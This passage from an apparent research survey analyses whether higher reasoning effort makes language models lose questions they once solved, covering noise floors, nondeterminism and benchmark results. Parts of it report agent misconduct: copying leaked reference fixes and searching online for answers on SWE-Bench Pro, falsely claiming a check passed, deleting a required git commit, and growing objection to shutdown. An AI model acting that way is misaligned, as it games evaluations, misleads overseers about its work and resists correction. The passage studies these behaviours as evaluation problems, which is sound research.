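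Split-sample selection helps here as well. If a small first round picks out 20 questions that may have regressed, and the evaluator tests only those on fresh runs, the correction is for 20 tests and n is 61. This requires 2,440 attempts in addition to the first round. The first round will miss some regressions. Someone who only wants to know how common regressions are, not which questions regressed, needs fewer runs per question because they can pool evidence over the benchmark.

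### Instability and the worst tail

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) pool the evidence this way in *The Illusion of Robustness*. They varied irrelevant context rather than reasoning budgets, placing about 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words before each question and measuring how the model's chance of a correct answer changed. The statistical problem is the same, because average accuracy hardly moved while the chance of a correct answer rose on some questions and fell on others.

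They used up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects), GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions). Each of eight models answered every question 20 times without added context and 20 times with it, twice for each of ten pseudo-word texts. The models ran without reasoning, or at the lowest available effort where reasoning could not be switched off. For each question, the change is the share correct with context minus the share correct without. The paper summarises the changes with two measures:

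- Instability is the average size of the change over all questions, ignoring its direction.
- Worst-tail degradation is the average fall among the 10% of questions that fell most.

Both measures are above zero even when context has no effect, because twenty runs give only an estimate of a solve probability. Ignoring the sign of a change makes every random error look like instability, and selecting the worst tenth favors cases that had bad luck. To estimate how much chance alone produces, the researchers sampled with replacement from only the runs without context, creating one simulated "without context" group and ten simulated "with context" groups. They calculated both measures on these groups, repeated the process 1,000 times, and subtracted the averages from the observed values. As a second check on the worst tail, they used split-sample selection, averaged over 200 random splits.

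Four of their 32 combinations of model and benchmark show the range of results, in percentage points:

| Model and benchmark | Change in accuracy | Instability: observed, floor | Instability after subtraction | Worst tail: observed, floor | Worst tail after subtraction | Worst tail, split sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | +0.3 | 4.6, 2.2 | 2.4 | 20.6, 10.6 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
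| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | −2.1 | 6.7, 2.1 | 4.6 | 36.8, 10.6 | 26.2 | 29.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | −2.1 | 6.6, 5.3 | 1.2 | 26.6, 18.1 | 8.5 | 10.1 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | −3.0 | 13.9, 2.6 | 11.3 | 65.3, 12.1 | 53.2 | 61.7 |

Mistral Large 3's accuracy on GPQA fell by three percentage points overall, but its success rate on the worst tenth of the questions fell by more than 50 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest instability, 13.6 points on GPQA, mostly because the pseudo-words helped it. For gpt-oss-120b, four fifths of the observed instability was noise, even with 20 runs on each side. The 95% interval for its split-sample figure runs from 1.7 to 20.9.

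The split-sample correction gives a higher figure than the subtraction in 31 of the 32 combinations, probably because the subtraction removes too much. It takes away the losses that chance would produce in the worst tail if there were no real changes, but genuine falls already make up part of that tail. Zhang and colleagues call the subtraction a noise-floor correction and don't present it as an unbiased estimate.

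Both measures would work equally well for comparing two reasoning budgets. In the 200-question example, where accuracy rises by 0.6 points, true instability is 4.4 points and true worst-tail degradation is 19. But one run at each budget would give an observed instability of 17.1 points and a floor of 15.8. Subtracting the floor leaves 1.3 points, less than a third of the true value, so the correction is of little use without repeated runs.

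The paper includes an experiment that measures sensitivity to the pseudo-words on MMLU-Pro at several reasoning-effort settings. For GPT-5.4, going from no reasoning to low effort sharply reduced both measures of sensitivity and raised accuracy without context from 81.2% to 87.9%. Going from medium to high effort did not reduce worst-tail degradation for either GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. At high effort, GPT-5.4's calculation errors had mostly disappeared, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. The experiment compares answers with and without context at each setting, but it does not count the questions a model gets right at lower effort and wrong at higher effort.

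### Why temperature 0 does not make runs repeatable

Setting a model's temperature to 0 doesn't remove the noise floor on a served model, one that answers many users' requests from shared hardware. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. At 0 it always picks the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding. In theory the same prompt then always gives the same text, but on a served model the text can still vary.

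Computers round the numbers they store, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute the varying order to the scheduling of parallel threads on the chip. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) quotes that explanation but argues that it is incomplete, because a graphics processor gives identical results each time it repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data. A server processes requests together in batches. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The same request sent twice can therefore give slightly different token probabilities. If the two leading tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one is chosen, and everything after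 it may change as well. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) adds that fixing the random seed does not help, because the seed controls only the sampling.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical, but a workload that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode in a widely used serving program.

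Long reasoning traces give these differences more chances to change the answer. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With the common 16-bit format BF16, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, or almost three of the 30 problems. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. Two models that don't write long traces varied by less than 2 points on AIME. Doing the calculations in 32-bit precision reduced the AIME variation to almost zero for all four models.

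Verma found that replacing the component of the serving program that computes attention also changed the generated text on 39% to 55% of prompts. Different text often leads to the same answer, so these are not flip rates. At temperature 0, such variation can also explain why a model loses a question when the token cap is raised, since a larger cap cannot by itself cause a loss.

On a fully deterministic system, the same-budget control gives zero losses, but chance can still cause losses between budgets because changing the effort setting changes the prompt and puts the model on a different reasoning path. With only one fixed path at each budget, the evaluator cannot tell whether a question got harder or a near-tie happened to go the other way. Estimating a solve probability requires some variation, so Yuan and colleagues recommend random sampling with several runs when resources allow, and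 32-bit precision when only a single greedy run is possible. Even with sampling, numerical differences do not average out completely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes them as a shift in the token probabilities themselves, which could also affect results above temperature 0.

### Error bars for evaluations

Recent work on error bars distinguishes two kinds of noise. Prediction noise arises because a model gives different answers to the same question, and data noise arises because the benchmark contains only some of the possible questions of its type. Wang, building on a 2024 paper by Evan Miller, measured both and found that prediction noise is usually larger in comparisons between pairs of models. Evaluators can reduce prediction noise by averaging repeated runs, but they can reduce data noise only by adding questions. On HumanEval's 164 programming tasks, two models with about 50%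 accuracy must differ by 11 points to reach significance if the evaluator runs each model once and doesn't pair their results by question. Pairing lowers the threshold to 8 points, and averaging repeated runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Only prediction noise matters for a claim that a model does worse at high effort on these particular questions. A claim that high effort loses 5% of questions of this type is also subject to data noise, which reruns can't remove.

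Many published error bars are too narrow or missing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Solomon Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for calculating error bars, reanalysed a public comparison of many models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

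The most useful way to calculate an interval for a loss rate is to resample whole questions, with all their runs, and recalculate the complete statistic each time, as Zhang and colleagues did. Runs of the same question are related, so treating 20 runs of 200 questions as 4,000 independent observations would make the interval much too narrow. The same resampling can give an interval for the excess of between-budget losses over the same-budget floor. Readers can check these figures only if they have the results for each question, which Wang asks benchmark maintainers to release, ideally with several runs per question.

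## The same models run at different effort settings

Sun and colleagues counted gains and losses between effort settings for eight models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-5.6-luna; Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5; and the open-weight models GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For each model, they changed only the effort setting and kept the tasks, prompts and surrounding software the same. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at none (reasoning switched off), low, medium, high and extra-high. For the other four, the highest setting is called max.

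| Benchmark | Tasks | Attempts per setting | A task counts as solved if |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 30 | 10 | any attempt is correct |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 4 | any attempt is correct |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 1 | the run passes within the task's time limit |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 44 | 1 | the run passes and costs no more than $5 |

Higher effort uses more time and money, and Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro limit both. An agent can therefore fail a task at high effort that it would have solved with another ten minutes or another dollar.

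### Losses on GPQA and Terminal-Bench

The paper's main example is the five GPQA questions that Inkling lost between low and medium effort despite a net gain of 16. Failing all four attempts at a question is weaker evidence of a regression than it seems, because GPQA questions have four answer options. A model that guesses at random gets at least one of four attempts right 68% of the time. If Inkling guessed on a question at both settings, it would have a 22% chance of losing it, so 23 such questions would be enough to produce five losses. That number is plausible, since Inkling still got 19% of its attempts wrong at medium effort. Inkling's developer, Thinking Machines, also says in *Thinking effort* that larger effort values don't guarantee higher accuracy on every sample.

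At extra-high effort, GPT-5.6-sol failed eight of the 76 Terminal-Bench tasks it had solved at high effort (10.5%, or 9% of all 89 tasks) and solved five it had failed. If losses and gains were equally likely, an imbalance at least this large in either direction would occur 58% of the time (exact McNemar test, p = 0.58), so the result is no reason to think that extra-high effort is worse than high.

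All eight models failed at least one Terminal-Bench task at their highest setting that they solved at their lowest. The paper shows most of the other counts of these lost tasks only in a plot, but for four models they can be calculated from another of its results. Sun and colleagues calculated how many tasks a user would solve by starting at low effort and retrying failures at the highest setting. That policy solves every task that either setting solves, so subtracting the number solved at the highest setting gives the number lost.

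| Model | Solved at low | Solved at highest setting | Lost | Rough number of losses between two runs at low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 68 | 73 | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 58 | 66 | 7 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51 | 67 | 6 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 69 | 65 | 10 | 8 |

The figures for GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 5 leave out one task, so each model could have one more loss. The last column estimates each model's noise floor by applying Wang's approximation to its accuracy at low effort. With noise floors this large, it would be more surprising for a model to lose no tasks than for eight models to each lose some. Only Kimi K3 lost more tasks than its estimated noise floor, and its ten losses against six gains give p = 0.45.

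### Settings at which the average falls

Average accuracy itself sometimes fell as effort increased. Kimi K3 solved 72 Terminal-Bench tasks (80.9%) at high effort and 65 (73.0%) at max. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 97.3% to 95.3% on AIME between high and max, GPT-5.6-sol from 91.0% to 90.7% on GPQA between low and medium, and Inkling from 31.5% to 29.2% on Terminal-Bench between low and medium.

Kimi K3's drop is the largest of these and means the model lost at least seven tasks. Whether the drop is statistically significant depends on how many tasks the model gained. Seven losses and no gains would give p = 0.016, eight and one would give 0.04, and nine and two would give 0.07. It is also the biggest drop among 20 steps between neighbouring reasoning settings on Terminal-Bench, so some drop of this kind was likely to turn up by chance. Time may also have contributed. Kimi K3 had five times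 the standard time limit, but the limit was the same at every setting, and max effort takes longer.

Larger falls occurred between no reasoning and low effort. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 67 Terminal-Bench tasks (75.3%) with reasoning switched off and 51 (57.3%) at low effort. The exact test gives p of at most about 0.05 for this difference, regardless of how many tasks flipped in each direction. Inkling also did better on Terminal-Bench without reasoning (42.7%) than at any of its reasoning settings. These comparisons are hard to interpret as a change of budget, because an agent without reasoning often takes more steps. On tasks that it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 model calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and the runs without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much.

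### Four runs per task on DeepSWE

One run per setting is weak evidence about agents, so Sun and colleagues repeated the analysis on data from DeepSWE, whose developers had released four runs per task at each setting. The data cover all 113 tasks and five of the eight models. As on GPQA, a task counts as lost only if all four runs at the higher setting failed.

Under this stricter rule, every model still lost at least one task at every step between neighbouring settings. GLM-5.2, for instance, gained 18 tasks and lost eight between high and max. Four of the models lost between two and 11 tasks between their lowest and highest settings. GPT-5.6-luna lost none, but it had solved only five tasks at low effort, so it could have lost five at most.

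Claude Sonnet 5 had 12 losses and seven gains between high and extra-high effort. The exact test gives p = 0.36, so the imbalance is no evidence that extra-high effort is worse overall. The number of losses is also unremarkable. Fitting the distribution Wang observed to Sonnet 5's success rate at extra-high effort predicts eight or nine losses between two sets of four runs, both at that setting. The same calculation predicts about five losses for GPT-5.6-sol, which had three.

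The DeepSWE data also contain a same-budget control, although the paper uses the figures for another purpose. It reports how often at least one of two runs succeeds, both for one run at the lower setting and one at the higher, and for two runs at the higher setting. Subtracting the higher setting's single-run accuracy from the first figure gives the loss rate, which is the share of tasks that the lower setting solves and the higher one fails. Subtracting it from the second gives the noise floor at the higher setting. The first figure minus the second therefore equals the loss rate minus the noise floor.

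| Model | Settings | One run at each setting, % | Two runs at the higher setting, % | Loss rate minus noise floor, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | low, extra-high | 57.1 | 70.6 | −13.5 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | low, extra-high | 64.6 | 72.0 | −7.4 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | low, extra-high | 76.8 | 79.9 | −3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | low, extra-high | 59.0 | 64.2 | −5.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | high, max | 57.5 | 61.5 | −4.0 |

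For all five models, fewer tasks go from solved to unsolved between the lower and higher settings than between two runs at the higher setting. This is partly because the lower setting solves fewer tasks. GPT-5.6-luna, which has the widest gap, solves only 2.8% of tasks even with two attempts at low effort. The control therefore can't rule out regressions on particular tasks, and it doesn't cover the step from high to extra-high.

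This fits a footnote in which Sun and colleagues say that reversals persist "at rates comparable to chance". In their abstract, they write that higher effort "frequently fails on tasks that lower effort solved". That describes the runs accurately, but a reader could easily conclude that the extra effort caused the failures, which the data do not show.

### More checking and longer runs

Even if higher effort causes few losses overall, it changes how agents work. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every setting, the average run grew from 14.7 calls at low effort to 28.4 at extra-high effort, and its cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Each call sends the run's history back to the model, so a run with twice as many calls can cost well over twice as much.

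To find out what the agents did with the extra steps, Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 label each step by type of behaviour in runs on 30 tasks from Terminal-Bench and 30 from SWE-Bench Pro. The biggest change was in evaluation, which includes planning a check, running it, and comparing the result with what the agent expected. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Sonnet 5 passed at both the lowest and highest settings, its average number of evaluation steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. On tasks it failed at both, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5. On SWE-Bench Pro, all eight models did more checking at higher effort on tasks where the result stayed the same, whether they passed at both settings or failed at both.

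An agent's own checks can also miss what the benchmark tests. In the Terminal-Bench task dna-insert, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest effort reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the benchmark's checking program showed that it did not. The low-effort run passed. GLM-5.2's max-effort run failed the task sanitize-git-repo even though it did more checking than the lower-effort run. It rewrote the code repository's history, which deleted a commit (a saved version of the code) that the benchmark required it to preserve. The lower-effort run kept that commit and passed.

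The sanitize-git-repo case suggests one way effort could cause a true regression, because an agent that takes more actions has more chances to break something that already works. The dna-insert case is a simpler error, where the agent was confident about a check it had got wrong. But each case compares only two runs. Nobody has shown that GLM-5.2 rewrites the history more often at max effort than at high, and running sanitize-git-repo a few dozen times at each setting would settle it.

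### Answers left in the repository

The SWE-Bench Pro results need a separate correction because some of the apparent benefit of high effort came from agents finding the answers. In each task, an agent has to fix a known problem in a real software project. In the benchmark's original environment, the project's stored history could include the human developers' fix, and an agent that looked there could copy this reference fix instead of writing its own.

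Agents read the reference fix far more often at high effort. GPT-5.6-sol did so on 15.9% of the tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra-high. In one example, the agent solved the task unaided with reasoning switched off, and the run cost $0.19. At extra-high effort it did much the same work, then came across the reference fix, overwrote its own solution with it, and submitted the copy. That run cost $1.00. The benchmark scored both runs as successes.

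Sun and colleagues therefore built a corrected environment without the project history and with restricted internet access. At their highest settings, all eight models solved fewer tasks there than in the original environment. The drops ranged from 11 to 30 percentage points and were significant for five models. The correction also changes how much effort appears to help. The table shows how many of the 44 tasks each model solved at its lowest and highest reasoning settings.

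| Model | Original environment | Corrected environment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 17 → 37 | 21 → 25 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 25 → 32 | 22 → 27 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 27 → 34 | 26 → 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24 → 35 | 25 → 22 |
| GLM-5.2 | 29 → 31 | 24 → 19 |
| Inkling | 8 → 29 | 11 → 24 |
| Kimi K3 | 29 → 41 | 24 → 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 26 → 37 | 24 → 32 |

With the correction, the average gain shrinks from 11.4 tasks to 3.6, and Claude Sonnet 5 goes from 11 tasks better at extra-high effort to three worse.

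The leaked answers probably hid losses as well as inflating gains. An agent that copies the reference fix at high effort passes the task even if its own attempt would have failed, so a task that it solved at low effort and would have lost at high effort is counted as solved at both. The paper's main-text plot of gains and losses on SWE-Bench Pro uses results from the original environment, so it probably makes high effort look safer than it is.

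The corrected environment may in turn slightly disadvantage high-effort runs. GPT-5.6-sol still tried to look up answers online on 68.2% of tasks at extra-high effort, compared with 9.1% at low effort, and the restrictions blocked those attempts. An agent that spends part of a $5 allowance on blocked searches has less left to solve the problem.

### One setting requested in two ways

*The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on the 30 AIME 2026 problems with two types of request, one that asked for high effort and one that left the effort field out. Anthropic's documentation gives high as the default, so the two requests should mean the same thing. The model attempted each problem five times with each type of request.

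The model was correct on 139 of 150 attempts with high effort requested and 137 of 150 with the effort field left out, a difference of 1.3 percentage points (95% interval −2.7 to +4.7). Results on individual problems were less stable. With high effort requested, problems 2, 11 and 15 had mixed outcomes over five attempts, which could be any combination of correct, wrong and missing answers. With the field left out, problems 15, 17, 18 and 25 had mixed outcomes. Only problem 15 was mixed in both settings.

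Even a strict definition of a loss can include a loss that is due to chance. On Problem 11, Sonnet 5 gave one correct answer and several wrong ones when high effort was requested, and was wrong all five times when the effort field was left out. Defining a loss as "solved at least once, then failed on every attempt" would count this as a loss, even though the two settings are documented as the same effort.

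Some apparent losses at high effort may come from calls on which Sonnet 5 hardly reasoned. The correct answer to problem 11 cost 39 cents, while the cheapest wrong answer cost less than a tenth of a cent, too little to pay for substantial reasoning. Sonnet 5 adjusts its own reasoning length on each call, so a high setting makes long reasoning likely but doesn't guarantee it. With high effort requested, nine of the 150 calls recorded no reasoning tokens.

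The comparison is an imperfect control. Requests that explicitly set effort to high cost about one cent more on average than those that omitted the field, a statistically significant difference, and Moon could not confirm from the raw responses that a missing field meant high. The queue also put the explicit request first in every pair. Results vary between studies too. Sun and colleagues measured 96.7% for Sonnet 5 at high effort on the same 30 problems, which is four points above Moon's figure but only 0.6 points below their own figure for extra-high effort.

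### Counts from other benchmarks and newer models

*CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between agents that operate computers, provides a larger set of paired results. It reports each model's gains and losses when effort is raised from low to high, and the counts imply about 600 tasks per model.

| Model | Lost | Gained | Change in pass rate, points | McNemar p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11 | 53 | +7.0 | 0.0000001 |
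| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 31 | +3.7 | 0.0007 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23 | 33 | +1.7 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18 | 27 | +1.5 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 24 | 26 | +0.3 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 34 | 34 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 34 | 33 | −0.2 | 1.00 |

Losses range from about 1.5% to just under 6% of all tasks. The two models that clearly improved lost the fewest tasks, while the two Flash models lost the most and did not improve. Gemini 3.6 Flash had 34 losses and 34 gains. Two runs at the same setting would tend to produce a similar balance, but so would equal numbers of real regressions and real gains. Some losses may come from the benchmark's limit of 20 steps per task. Claude Opus 4.8 ran out of steps on 0.8% of tasks at low effort and 6.2% at high effort.

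*LOLPlay* (Yu, 2026) tests OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol on 36 tasks in the video game *League of Legends*, such as reaching a given level or buying a certain item within a time limit. The agents play from screenshots. Each model attempted every task once at each effort setting (low, medium and high), and the paper lists every result.

| Model | Solved at low, medium, high | Low to medium | Medium to high | Low to high |
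|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 9, 9, 6 | 2 lost, 2 gained | 4 lost, 1 gained | 4 lost, 1 gained |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5, 4, 4 | 1 lost, 0 gained | 2 lost, 2 gained | 3 lost, 2 gained |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2, 1, 0 | 1 lost, 0 gained | 1 lost, 0 gained | 2 lost, 0 gained |

GPT-6 Astra's equal scores at low and medium effort hide four flips, as do GPT-6.1 Sol's equal scores at medium and high effort. With so few tasks, none of the imbalances between losses and gains is statistically significant. For example, four losses and one gain give p = 0.38.

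Still, there is good reason to expect real losses here, because the game keeps running while the model reasons. GPT-6 Astra took 7.5 seconds per response at low effort and 16.7 at high, and its average responses per task fell from 43.9 to 27.1. In one run at medium effort, a single response took 145 seconds. By the time the agent clicked on the enemy it had seen, its character had died and returned to base. A model can fail such a task even if the extra reasoning improves every decision. But Yu did not run the game with the clock paused, so the harm from delay remains an inference.

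*CaveBench* (2026) shows models pictures of the inside of a machine and asks which controls someone operated on the outside. GPT-6.1 Sol rose from 59.5% at low effort to 74.0% at high effort on 200 questions, ten for each of 20 machines. On one machine it fell from seven correct answers to five, so it missed at least two questions it had solved at low effort. A drop of two in ten on the worst of 20 machines could easily be due to chance. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 31 correct answers in total to 16, so it lost at least 15 questions it had solved. That fall is statistically significant even in the least favourable case, where the model lost all 31 and gained 16 others (exact test, p of about 0.04).

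Other recent evaluations publish only averages by effort setting, but several show how much results vary when the setting stays the same. *Bench the Weights* (2026) had agents debug neural networks under a 25-minute limit. Claude Opus 5.5's two runs at medium effort scored 18% and 28%, further apart than its averages at any two settings. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2% at high effort and 93.0% at extra-high on 26 long computer tasks. On another set of 50 tasks, five runs at low effort ranged from 87.6% to 91.6%. In a pilot for *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs on several research tasks ended either near the best score or at zero. With only one run per setting, the score on such a task can fall from near the best to zero even if the change in effort had no effect.

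More reasoning does not necessarily make a model more consistent, either. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) measures how often models answer an easy question correctly on every repeated try and close variant. Going from low to max effort increased Claude Opus 5.5's average reasoning from 252 to 5,162 tokens, but its consistency rose by only 2 percentage points, well within the margin of error. On the visual questions, consistency went from 51.9% to 51.5%.

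## Tasks on which average accuracy itself falls with more reasoning

In most comparisons between effort settings, accuracy rose or held steady, and chance could explain the flips from correct to incorrect. Sun and colleagues found a few settings at which average accuracy fell, but most of those drops were also small enough to be chance. A drop clearly too large for chance is much stronger evidence of true regressions than a list of flipped questions, because the average probability of a correct answer can fall only if the model becomes less likely to solve at least one question under the test conditions.

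When average accuracy falls, the share of questions that flipped from correct to incorrect is at least as large as the fall, as the bounds on losses showed. The share can be larger because flips in the other direction offset some of the losses, but not much larger if the model started near 100%, since it then had few wrong answers to correct.

### Counting an apple and an orange

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where accuracy falls with longer reasoning, which they call inverse scaling. They tested nine reasoning models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1. Accuracy did not fall on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks such as GSM8K, so the researchers built tasks on which it might.

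The simplest task is counting two fruits. Each prompt opens with a statement such as "You have an apple and an orange", adds one to five distracting snippets, and ends by asking how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. The snippets are mathematical in half of the 5,000 questions and Python code in the other half.

Here is an invented question on the same pattern: "You have an apple and an orange. There is a 40% chance that the apple is a Gala and a 25% chance that the orange is a navel. Calculate how many fruits you have." A model that answers immediately gives the correct answer, 2, but one that reasons at length may multiply the two probabilities, get 10%, and then try to use that number. In the traces that Gema and colleagues read, models typically started on the distractors, considered the simple answer, and then returned to the distractors and answered incorrectly. The models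 also tried to use every piece of information in the prompt, which helps on most exam problems but not on these questions.

The researchers set the budget by putting a number of tokens in the system prompt, along with a keyword such as "think harder" or "ultrathink" and an instruction in capitals to use all the thinking tokens. They switched reasoning off for a budget of zero. OpenAI's models ran at low, medium and high effort instead. Each model answered every question three times at each budget.

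Claude Opus 4 answered almost every question correctly without reasoning. With longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to 85–90% on questions with mathematical distractors and to about 80% on those with Python code. Because it started near 100%, correct answers that became incorrect must have made up close to 10–15% of all answers on the first set and 20% on the second. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 also fell. The paper counts a drop as inverse scaling only if it is larger than 2 points and the 95% intervals don't overlap, so these drops exceed their error bars.

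Some models did not lose accuracy with more reasoning. On the mathematical distractors, o3 and o3-mini stayed near 100% at every effort level. On the Python distractors, OpenAI's models improved with more effort but still scored below Claude Opus 4.

OpenAI's models had more trouble with questions that looked like famous puzzles. One question gives the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, as in the birthday paradox, and then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1. But o3 did better on such questions when the researchers added more distractors. They suggest that the distractors made the puzzle harder to recognise, so o3 no longer applied the memorised solution. That is plausible, but o3's reasoning is hidden, so the only evidence for it is the accuracy pattern.

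The effect also depends on the topic of the distractors. Accuracy never dropped by more than about 2 points when the distractors were remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases or AI alignment instead of mathematics and code.

### Predicting grades and solving logic puzzles

In a second task, models predict a student's grade from 0 to 10 using facts about daily life, such as hours of study, hours of sleep and stress level. Study time has by far the strongest correlation with grades in the real data, at 0.73. As Claude Opus 4's reasoning budget grew, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and became less accurate. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse, while Qwen3-32B improved. Adding 8 or 16 other students and their actual grades to the prompt removed the problem for every model except o3-mini.

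Answers on this task aren't marked correct or incorrect, so there are no flips to count. The error measure gives extra weight to large mistakes. DeepSeek R1 sometimes gave a student's ID number instead of a grade, and the researchers had to cap the error at 1,000. A few such mistakes can outweigh hundreds of ordinary errors, so R1's results here are a poor guide to its typical prediction.

The third task is a set of 200 zebra puzzles, which give clues about several people and ask, for example, what position the designer is in. The model has to keep track of many clues at once, and most of the puzzles include irrelevant ones. Here the results depended heavily on how Gema and colleagues varied reasoning length.

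### Separating length from confusion

Besides setting budgets, the researchers let each model choose its own length. They collected five responses to every question, sorted them from shortest to longest, and compared the accuracy of the shortest responses with that of the second-shortest, and so on. The two methods often disagree:

| Task | When the researchers asked for more reasoning | When they compared shorter and longer responses |
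|---|---|---|
| Counting, mathematical distractors | Claude models fell, o3 and o3-mini stayed level, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B rose | Claude models, o4-mini and all three open-weight models fell |
| Counting, Python distractors | Claude models fell, OpenAI models rose | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 fell, most others changed little |
| Grades, no examples | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and o3-mini got worse, Qwen3-32B improved | Only Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly got worse |
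| Zebra puzzles | Claude models and o3-mini rose, most others were noisy | All nine models fell |

Confusion could also explain the results in the last column, by causing both the length and the error. Suppose a model makes a mistake early in a zebra puzzle, runs into a contradiction, tries other arrangements, and gives a wrong answer after a very long trace. In a run without the early mistake, it finishes quickly and is right. The shortest responses would then be the most accurate even if the extra reasoning did no harm, or corrected some of the runs that had gone wrong. Comparing five responses to the same question controls for question difficulty, as Gema and colleagues intended, but not for chance differences between runs. Their description of the longest zebra traces, in which the model tests many hypotheses to try to resolve contradictions, fits this explanation well.

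The five responses also come from the same setting, so a question that the model got right in its shortest response and wrong in its longest is not a loss between budgets. This matters for the most dramatic figure in the paper, DeepSeek R1's fall from 70% to 30% on counting questions with five distractors. It comes from sorting responses by length, and no such fall appeared when the researchers set the budget. The zebra puzzles are an even clearer case, since asking the Claude models for more reasoning raised their accuracy while their longer responses were less accurate. (For R1, the paper's main text reports a pronounced fall on the zebra puzzles with set budgets, but its appendix calls the same trend flat to noisy.)

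Confusion can't explain the results with set budgets, because the researchers chose the budget before each run began. Asking for more reasoning therefore did make the Claude models less accurate on the counting tasks. It is unclear how much of the effect comes from the length of the reasoning and how much from the strange instruction to use every token. To check, the researchers kept reasoning switched on throughout but told the models that they did not need to use the whole budget. All three Claude models still lost accuracy on the tasks with mathematical distractors, although the two Claude 4 models did so only when there were several distractors. With Python distractors, Opus 4 lost less accuracy than before and Sonnet 3.7 lost none. The instruction to use every token probably made the losses worse, but it did not cause all of them.

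Gema and colleagues also asked models about being shut down, and scored the attitude expressed rather than correctness. The share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47% as the reasoning budget grew, so at least 13% of its answers changed from acceptance to objection. For o3, acceptance rose from 72% to 76%. Most of the paper's other safety tests showed no clear trend.

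### Answers that spread out

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, found that accuracy fell on ordinary mathematics benchmarks when they made small models reason far beyond their natural length. They tested three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. They lengthened the reasoning through budget forcing with repeated "Wait"s and shortened it with a cap.

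On GSM8K, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. During that fall, at least 17% of the questions, or about 224, must have gone from correct to incorrect, and nearly 30% could have. Even if nearly 30% did, which is the least favourable case for significance, the fall would be about ten standard errors. The other models and benchmarks showed the same rise and fall.

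Their explanation is that longer reasoning spreads out the model's answers. In a simplified model, an answer is a point on a line, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The reward is a bell curve of width w around the correct answer, and d is the distance between the model's typical answer and the correct one. The average reward is then

1/√(2π(w² + s²)) × exp(−d² / (2(w² + s²)))

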